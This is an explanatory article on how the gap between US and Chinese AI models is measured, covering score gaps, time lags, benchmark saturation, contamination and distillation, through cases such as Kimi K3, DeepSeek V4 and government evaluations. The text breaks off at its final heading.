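# Benchmark saturation, distillation and the measured gap between US and Chinese AI models

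## How a gap between two countries' models is measured

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI language models. Since 2023, researchers and governments have tried to quantify the gap between the two countries' models, but their estimates differ widely. People well outside the field use these estimates in arguments over export controls on chips, whether to regulate AI, and whether the United States is in a race it could lose.

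In spring 2026, the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one and called the gap "effectively closed". On 1 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated by then.

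US and Chinese models look nearly level in Stanford HAI's figure, while the American lead looks comfortable in the government's. The figures differ because the two institutions measured different things in different units and chose different Chinese models, not because either miscalculated. Stanford HAI used Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

### Which models stand for a country

Testers measure the gap between two countries by comparing the best model from each. The result doesn't show how many good models a country has, what they cost or how many people use them. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date, and "the frontier" is the level those models have reached.

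A country's "best" model nearly always means the best one that the public can use, because outsiders can seldom test any others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared that Chinese model with several American ones on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, scored 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57.2%. The gap was therefore 19 or 36 points, depending on whether a model with restricted access counts. CAISI had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these runs to stop them from refusing tasks, so even the GPT-5.5 it tested differed slightly from the one customers get.

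### Score gap, percentage gap, rank and lag

On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 81% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74%. The *score gap* is the difference between the two scores, seven percentage points. The *percentage gap* is that difference divided by the lower score, about 9%. Stanford's 2.7% is also a percentage gap. Because a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts, it is misleading on a scale with an arbitrary zero, but not on a test where zero means the model solved nothing.

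A rank doesn't show how far apart two models are, and a model can top one ranking while doing much worse than its rivals on another. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one website's tests of front-end coding, meaning the visible part of web pages and apps. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead was almost gone. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test by the British and American government institutes, in which the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

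Ranks also exaggerate small differences when several models have similar scores. In October 2026 Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took second place on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, by the software developer Willison (2026), lists scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi, and 53 for each of three American flagships. A two-point lead was enough to rank Kimi above all three. The gap between the top American and Chinese models was three points, and the scores of the three models at 53 did not affect it.

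A *lag* is the time between an American model reaching some level and a Chinese model reaching it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. That lag of 14 months is the longest in Epoch AI's series, which begins in 2023. The shortest was four months.

The measured gap depends on which American model the Chinese one has matched, which can be a matter of judgement. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted back from the release of Kimi K3 and got seven days to GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 to Fable 5 and 49 to Claude Opus 4.8. The gap also depends on the subject being tested. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be similar overall to an American model from December 2025, a gap of six months, but similar in cyber skills to one from February 2026,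 a gap of four months.

The score gap and the time lag can change in different ways. Suppose the leading country's best model improves on a test every six months, and the trailing country's best model matches each score exactly six months later.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Leader ahead by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 50% | 6 months |
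| 12 | 75 | 60 | 15 points | 25% | 6 months |
| 18 | 85 | 75 | 10 points | 13% | 6 months |
| 24 | 91 | 85 | 6 points | 7% | 6 months |

A journalist could correctly report from the table either that the lead had fallen from 50% to 7% in a year and a half, using the percentage column, or that it had not changed, using the last column.

The score gap equals the points the leader gained during the lag, so it shrinks in this example because the leader gains fewer points in each half-year. If the leader's gains grew instead, the score gap would widen while the follower stayed exactly six months behind. The gains may be shrinking because progress has really slowed, or because the test is running out of questions that any model still gets wrong.

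Epoch AI publishes both the score gap and the time lag for a related comparison, between models that anyone can download and the best models that can't be downloaded. An earlier edition put the gap at about 7 points on Epoch AI's index, or three months. The May 2026 edition, which covers the months since January, put it at 8 points, or four months, so the score gap had grown by about a seventh and the lag by a third.

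### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. For example, the version of SWE-bench Verified that CAISI runs has 489 problems from 12 public code repositories. For each problem, the model gets the code and a description of what is wrong, and its score comes from running tests on the resulting code.

A benchmark is *saturated* when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. On OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97%, a difference of about one problem. A gap computed from those scores will be small however far apart the models are.

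*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because published questions spread across the web and developers train on web data. A contaminated score reflects memory as well as skill. The usual remedy is a *private benchmark*, whose makers do not publish the tasks, so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI's PortBench, for example, is a private benchmark that asks a model to rewrite small programs in another programming language. Keeping the tasks secret also prevents outsiders from checking them.

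*Arena*, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A formula like the one used to rate chess players turns the votes into an *Arena rating*, and only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Arena has no answer key, so its ratings measure voters' preferences. Stanford's 2.7% figure and Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding both come from these ratings.

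A *combined index* is one number computed from many benchmarks. The two most quoted are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months using its own scale, built from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It borrowed the method from exam design, where statisticians estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same results.

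An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can download and run. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by running it on servers it rented, without going through the Chinese company. Epoch AI points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed. Comparisons of open and closed models are therefore often used as comparisons of China and the United States. For example, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported a British government study as finding that Chinese open-weight models now perform like closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier.

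*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies commonly do this with the outputs of their own models. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek published a mid-sized Alibaba model that it had trained further on the outputs of its own DeepSeek-R1. The dispute is over Chinese companies doing the same with the outputs of American models.

### Confounds and misreadings

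A *confound* changes the measured gap without an equal change in ability. For example, CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. With it, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025, against 100% for GPT-5.5. Omitting the formatting instructions therefore makes the gap several times as wide, though the model is the same.

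A bias in benchmark scores does not necessarily distort the gap between two countries' models. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared developers' own benchmark results with independent ones and found the developers' figures five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. If both sides' scores are five points too high, the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Contamination would distort the gap if it were worse in one country's models. Saturation shrinks the gap even when it affects both sides equally, because scores near the maximum have little room to differ. These effects and the choice of metric can change the measured gap substantially; SPAR found that it varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

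Other mistakes come from misinterpreting an accurate measurement. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on an American model's answers, and the new model then solves hard problems. That ability is real, so the score is good evidence of what a hacker could do with the model. But it is weak evidence of the company's independent research strength, since it may depend on having an American model to learn from. A narrow gap in scores can also exist alongside a wide gap in the means to build the next model. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which asks whether companies with so much less computing power can keep pace through distillation and talent.

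The two kinds of error can overlap. Distillation is also a confound if it raises a model's scores on familiar kinds of questions more than its ability to do unfamiliar work.

"Eight months behind" means that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. It doesn't mean that DeepSeek will need eight months to match the best American model of the day.

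### Models and dates

Ten models come up repeatedly in the dispute.

| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | 14 March 2023 |
| o1 | OpenAI (US) | 17 December 2024, for the version rated on Arena |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 20 January 2025, open-weight |
| o3 | OpenAI (US) | announced 20 December 2024, released 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 7 August 2025 |
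| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | April 2026, open-weight |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 13 June 2026 to subscribers, weights on 16 June |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 16 July 2026, weights on 27 July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 23 October 2026, weights promised by 4 November and since published |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 9 November 2026 |

Two of the entries are closely related to other models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

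Several models have more than one date. Among the Chinese models, the dates are three days apart for GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), and 11 days apart for Kimi K3, whose weights went online the day before Lv (2026) reported their release in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. OpenAI announced o3 nearly four months before releasing it, so counting from the announcement instead of the release would put any Chinese model that matched o3 that much further behind.

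## The case that Chinese models have nearly caught up

Most people who think Chinese models have nearly caught up, including the Chinese companies that build them, accept that the best American models are still better. They argue that the difference is small, has shrunk a great deal since 2023 and no longer matters for most of the work people give to AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, made a bolder claim. It opened with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone."

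### The percentages

Stanford HAI based its finding that the gap had "effectively closed" on Arena ratings. The United States had a large lead in 2023. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was rated 1,400 and OpenAI's o1 was rated 1,405, which Stanford HAI counts as a Chinese model briefly matching the best American one. It adds that the two countries have traded first place several times since early 2025. By March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from TikTok's creator ByteDance, was rated 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7%.

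In these ratings, the US lead mostly disappeared before February 2025 and has stayed small since, although it was nearly eight times as wide in March 2026 as in February 2025. OpenAI's best model, at 1,481, was 22 points behind Anthropic's and 17 points ahead of ByteDance's. From these ratings alone, it would be hard to explain why OpenAI counts as a frontier company and ByteDance doesn't.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, tracks the American lead on LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. That lead kept falling in 2026. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported an average lead of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, then 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the next figure from Bloomberg Intelligence. 凤凰网科技's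 *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

| Date | Series | Best US model | Best Chinese model | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stanford HAI, from Arena | 1,405 | 1,400 | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI, from Arena | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | not given | not given | about 9% |
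| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | not given | not given | 6% |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, from LiveBench | 83.4 | 81.1 | about 3% |

The two series don't form a single trend. Early in 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 15%, while Stanford HAI put it at 2.7% at about the same time. A percentage of an Arena rating is also an odd measure. Within the LiveBench series, the fall from 15% to 3% in less than a year is large, but it depends on one top model. DeepSeek ranked sixth with a score of 81.1, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

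### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 gave the view its best single exhibit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post, has a table of 35 results for K3 and its rivals. Counting the rows gives this record against the three American models that matter most:

| Rival | K3 ahead | Tied | K3 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 1 | 22 |

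Moonshot had no Sol result for one of the 35 tests. By Moonshot's own figures, K3 beat Sol on more than half of the tests and clearly beat Opus 4.8, which had been the leading American model weeks earlier. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June.

There are reasons to discount the table a little. Moonshot chose the tests, and three of them are its own. Five of K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 are by less than one point, and it lost by almost ten on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The Fable 5 column also includes answers from Opus 4.8, which stepped in when Fable 5 refused a request under its usage policy. K3 won by 42 to 35 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, but Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, discloses that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 35% of the tasks and acknowledges that this may have lowered its score. Moonshot also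 raised Fable 5's result on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, from 84.6 to 88.0, cutting K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3.

But Moonshot also made a revision in K3's favor. It raised the model's score on Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools, from 73.2 to 76.5, turning losses to Opus 4.8 and Sol into narrow wins.

Some of the evidence came from outside the company. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 came first for front-end coding on Arena, and that it tied Sol and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8 on the site's broader text ranking. Only Fable 5 did better than K3 on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' evaluation of office work. K3 did much worse in independent tests of its hacking skills, but a buyer in July 2026 had good reason to shortlist it for coding and office work.

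### More than one company

In early 2025 the case rested largely on DeepSeek, whose success could have been an exception. By March 2026 four Chinese companies had models within 40 points of each other on Arena: ByteDance at 1,464, Z.ai at 1,454, Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model programs by itself over many steps. In July, Kimi K3 came out and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, took Kimi's arrival as a sign that Z.ai's success "was not a one-off".

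*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its latest model, gives the model a score of 74.2% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for Sol. On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, the model scored 54.8%, the highest of the models compared, and Opus 5 was second at 50.3%. It has about a third as many parameters as V4 Pro, the Chinese model that CAISI had placed eight months behind. DeepSeek attributed much of the new model's performance to better training data and wrote that it had introduced no new algorithms in the later stages of training.

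People who think the gap is nearly gone also cite published research as evidence that Chinese companies do more than copy, since the companies have described many of their methods in detail. DeepSeek trained R1 with a technique called GRPO, in which the model produces a group of answers to one question and learns from how each compares with the others under fixed rules. This removes the need for a second model to judge the answers. American developers have adopted the technique, including Nvidia, which used it to train its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models in 2025. The closed American laboratories publish so little about training that outsiders can't tell how much they have borrowed.

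Chinese laboratories also borrow from American research. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that American researchers published in 2024. Still, when working with a million tokens of text (chunks that are often a short word or part of one), V4 needed only 27% as much computation as its predecessor to produce each token. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks V4 shows that the US lead is holding. But in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), he granted that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace in this kind of efficiency.

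### Developers who switched

A company can train a model to do well on tests, but it is harder to fool customers who run the model every day and pay for each token. Much of the evidence about which models these customers choose comes from OpenRouter, which lets developers use many companies' models through one connection. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. They ranked first for the 30th week in a row, and six of the nine most-used models were Chinese.

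OpenRouter's American business customers matter more for this argument because they can easily use any American model. *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* (许) reports that the Chinese share of these companies' tokens was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The share stayed above 30% every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46%. Lindy, an American AI start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June, and its chief executive, Flo Crivello, expected to save millions of dollars within months. On the developer platform Vercel, daily use of GLM-5.2 grew about 27-fold in the first full week after its launch.

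Price alone can't explain why these customers chose Chinese models. Chinese open-weight models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Justin Summerville of OpenRouter. But DeepSeek-R1 was already cheap in January 2025, and American companies on the platform rarely used Chinese models for the next six months. Better models are the natural explanation for what changed between then and 2026, though not the only one. American laboratories were raising the prices of their flagship models over the same period, and companies' AI bills had grown large enough that they began checking them.

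Token counts also overstate how much customers spend on cheap models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported 61.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 21.8 trillion for American ones in a week in September. If the Chinese tokens cost 75% less, roughly the middle of Summerville's range, customers spent more on the American models. About a third of that week's traffic belonged to neither group, and the figures exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The low prices also come from competition, not only from efficient engineering. In 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), Lea describes more than 1,100 language models competing for low-margin business in China, and doubts that the industry will make a profit before 2030.

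Kimi K3 would be a better test of demand for quality. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses was not the price of a discount substitute. K3 was still 40% cheaper than Opus 4.8, according to Axios. But it wasn't among the heavily used models that China Daily named in October, which were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, Tencent's Hy4 Preview and two from the phone maker Xiaomi.

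Adoption does support the claim that Chinese models are good enough for many uses. Summerville considers the new open models useful for everything except the most complex tasks, and a company like Lindy wouldn't have moved all its traffic to a model that broke its product. Michael Horowitz, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that American models remain ahead but that national power will come more from deploying good-enough systems quickly and widely than from leading at the frontier, and Chinese models already have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

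### Can one artefact explain all of it?

The best argument for taking the convergence seriously is that it shows up in measures with different weaknesses. Arena ratings have no maximum, so they can't saturate as LiveBench scores can, and Moonshot didn't choose Arena's voters as it chose the tests in its launch table. Contamination can raise a model's benchmark score, but it doesn't help the model sort email for a start-up's customers. To explain the convergence away, a sceptic has to find either a separate fault in each measure or a single cause that affects them all.

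Distillation from American models is the most plausible single cause, since it might well raise test scores, votes and usefulness together. But a sceptic who argues this would be explaining how China caught up, without showing that a gap remains.

The argument is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses the whole trend, but it is weaker support for near-parity, because the measures moved at different times. The gap on Arena had almost closed by February 2025. The gap on LiveBench was still in double figures a year later, and by then American companies on OpenRouter had already begun switching to Chinese models. Either those companies trusted other measures or, more likely, they had decided that a model some way behind the best was good enough at the price.

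### What its holders concede

DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its model trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". It based the estimate on reasoning benchmarks, where V4 Pro at its highest effort setting beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company ranked V4 slightly below the leading closed models in agentic work. On 30 coding tasks taken from its engineers' work, V4 Pro passed 67%, against 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was by then about half a year old. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4 Pro was ready to be their main coding model. Just over half said yes and another 39% leaned that way, though they were judging their employer's product.

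Five months later DeepSeek made a stronger claim, writing that V4.1 Flash could match closed frontier models "on the vast majority of benchmarks". In the same report, the model scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ahead of Opus 5 at 89.1%, but only 31.2% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5 scored 51.8%. DeepSeek acknowledged the second result as a remaining gap in scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

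Moonshot also acknowledged that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and Sol, and that users would notice the difference. K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis' ranking in July to ninth by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. In ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile".

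Chinese experts point to weaknesses that a leaderboard may not show. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state telecoms research academy, considers Chinese models broadly comparable to US models in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, wants China to catch up in advanced chips and produce more breakthroughs of its own instead of improving on other people's.

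Estimates of the remaining lag vary widely, even among people impressed by the Chinese models. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research, puts it at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimates six to nine months, which he thinks is close enough for many mainstream uses.

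## The case that the US lead has held, and the case against counting in months

Kyle Chan's estimate of six to nine months can also support the opposite conclusion. Dan Wang gives the same range in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026) and takes it to mean that the United States has "the undisputed lead on AI models". On this reading, the lag has hardly changed since 2023, regardless of how benchmark scores have changed. Other critics of the near-parity claim object to measuring the gap in months, because they think the figure doesn't help with the decisions people use it for.

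### Seven months, on average

The best evidence for a steady lead is Epoch AI's combined index. Every model to top it since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The lag has varied considerably around that average. In July 2025 a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on the index, passing the 144.0 of a Gemini 2.5 Pro model that Google had announced four months earlier. But o3, which OpenAI released three weeks after Google's announcement, scored 146.8, and no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had matched it by December 2025, eight months later. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max, the best Chinese model in the data, is 139.8 to 153.2, which includes the scores of both o3 and the much newer GPT-5.2. The average is therefore more reliable than any single reading, but it predates Kimi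 K3, so it can't refute the view that the gap closed in July 2026.

The lag has stayed about the same for three years. In April 2026 Epoch AI tentatively suggested that this is because the ratio of computing power has also held steady, with many Chinese companies having around a tenth of what the American leaders have. A company that is behind can invent better methods, copy other people's or train on a rival's outputs (distillation), but it only catches up if these help it more than they help the rival. Epoch AI doubts that invention does, since testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Each side also copies the other's methods. Epoch AI thinks distillation favours the follower, but probably not by enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

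Copying is also slow, which could keep a follower behind even with equal resources. A small academic team needed about seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Even a company that knew exactly what to copy on the day of a release might need three months for the training run.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern predicted in 2024 that Chinese AI would always somehow be "just 6 months behind". He blamed politics, saying that founders who become too prominent get into trouble, researchers who study abroad come under suspicion, and the Communist Party has other priorities. The six-month figure has held up well. His explanation is harder to test, because he expected the lag to persist even without sanctions, and the United States has restricted chip exports to China throughout.

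### Amodei's reading of DeepSeek

When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that nothing unusual had happened. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and had been lobbying for tighter controls, but the essay sets out its arithmetic clearly enough to check.

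DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at about $6 million. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so by early 2025 a model as good as Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three or four times less than they did. He judged V3 to be worse than those models, by a margin equivalent to halving the training budget. The expected saving was therefore about eightfold, and DeepSeek's was no larger. Amodei thought the saving was notable because a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate it.

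He summed up V3 as close in performance to American models seven to 10 months older. This is the time between training runs. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. The two releases, in June and December 2024, were only six months apart. A reply on Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO: is DeepSeek-R1 a revolution in AI?*, objected that the Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was an updated version. Anthropic had released that update in October, two months before V3.

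The objection is fair, but two months would be too short a lag, because V3 hadn't matched the updated Sonnet. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 passed the updated Sonnet five months after that Sonnet was released.

Amodei also wrote that several companies could train good reasoning models for the moment because the method was new and still cheap, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as they spent more. He predicted that the best models would need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have them, but thought China would get them only if export controls failed.

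The rapid separation didn't happen. Nearly two years later, Wang put the lag at six to nine months, about the same as Amodei's estimate. But Amodei had tied his larger claim to the chips of 2026 and 2027, and in late 2026 several writers began to report that the American lead was growing.

### Signs of a widening lag in late 2026

On 8 December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, was 12th with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

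Most of that increase seems to come from a change in the test. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index, three points behind the leader. In December no Chinese model scored above 47, although Kimi K3.1 Pro hadn't got worse. A new version of the index gives 60% of its weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent (the categories overlap). Huxiu thinks this version exposed weaknesses in Chinese models in science and software engineering. The gap then widened from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one.

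Only those last six points suggest that the lead has grown. The other 12 may mean the lead was always larger than the old index showed. Even the six points may overstate the growth, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 a month earlier, and a gap is usually near its widest soon after the leader's release.

Two articles from the end of November gave the change in months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, wrote that the American lead had grown from between three and six months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. A nine-month gap would be within the range Epoch AI had already recorded. Earlier in the year, Tang Jie, the Tsinghua computer scientist behind Z.ai, had suggested that the gap might be widening. His remark was less specific but more striking,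 because his company has little to gain from people believing it.

The case for a growing lag has so far depended more on reasons to expect one than on measurements. The main reason is computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that American production in 2026 will be equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or around 1% to 2% as much. Wang, however, thinks the United States has only about seven times China's total computing capacity. Chinese companies have much more capacity than Huawei could have supplied at that rate, largely because they have bought, rented or smuggled Nvidia chips. If the United States shut off that supply, the ratio would get worse for China every year.

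The United States also has more money to spend. In testimony for Brookings, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with Microsoft's roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone.

The use of AI in AI research could add to the US lead, because the companies with the best models and the most computing power would gain the most. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1%, and that the average OpenAI researcher gets 5.7 working days of work from AI agents each day, up from half a day. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they make progress. OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent was also doubling every month. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, of Epoch AI, similarly took this as some evidence that the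 researchers found the agent valuable, but as weak evidence that AI progress was about to become self-sustaining.

Parekh writes that for two years Chinese companies relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American laboratories moved against all three at once. If Parekh is right that this access matters, the effects of the restrictions should appear in the models that Chinese companies release in 2027, since their 2026 models came mostly from work done before the restrictions.

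### What if American companies slowed down?

By autumn 2026 several heads of American AI companies, including Amodei, wanted to slow frontier development for safety. This is called *pacing*, and the main objection is that China would catch up. People therefore look at China's lag to judge how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

In their LessWrong post of 1 December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object to using the figure this way. They want to know how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, and today's lag can't show that because it arose while both countries were going as fast as they could.

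They divide the capabilities of Chinese models into two kinds. *Homegrown* capabilities come from China's own computing power, talent and data. *US-derived* capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American firms, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their work. If American companies slowed down, China's homegrown progress would not slow, but progress that depends on new American models would.

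Suppose, for example, that the United States is eight months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. American companies then work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of their normal progress.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Chinese progress in that year | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months' worth | 2 months |
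| Half | 9 months' worth | 5 months |
| All | 6 months' worth | 8 months |

The lag is eight months in every row before the slowdown, so it can't tell a policymaker which row describes the world.

The table makes dependence look a little more reassuring than it is. A company eight months behind could keep learning from existing American models, and its progress might not slow until it had nearly caught up. But learning from a rival's models is a poor way to overtake it. In a long American slowdown, China would overtake the US if its progress were largely homegrown, but might draw level and then stall if it depended heavily on American models.

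People disagree about which of these is closer to the truth. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, and that analysts attribute part of the narrowing to greater efficiency. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. A sharp slowdown in China after the restrictions of November 2026 would suggest heavy dependence on American models, but the cause would be hard to isolate because chips and model outputs became harder to get at the same time.

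### Other things to count

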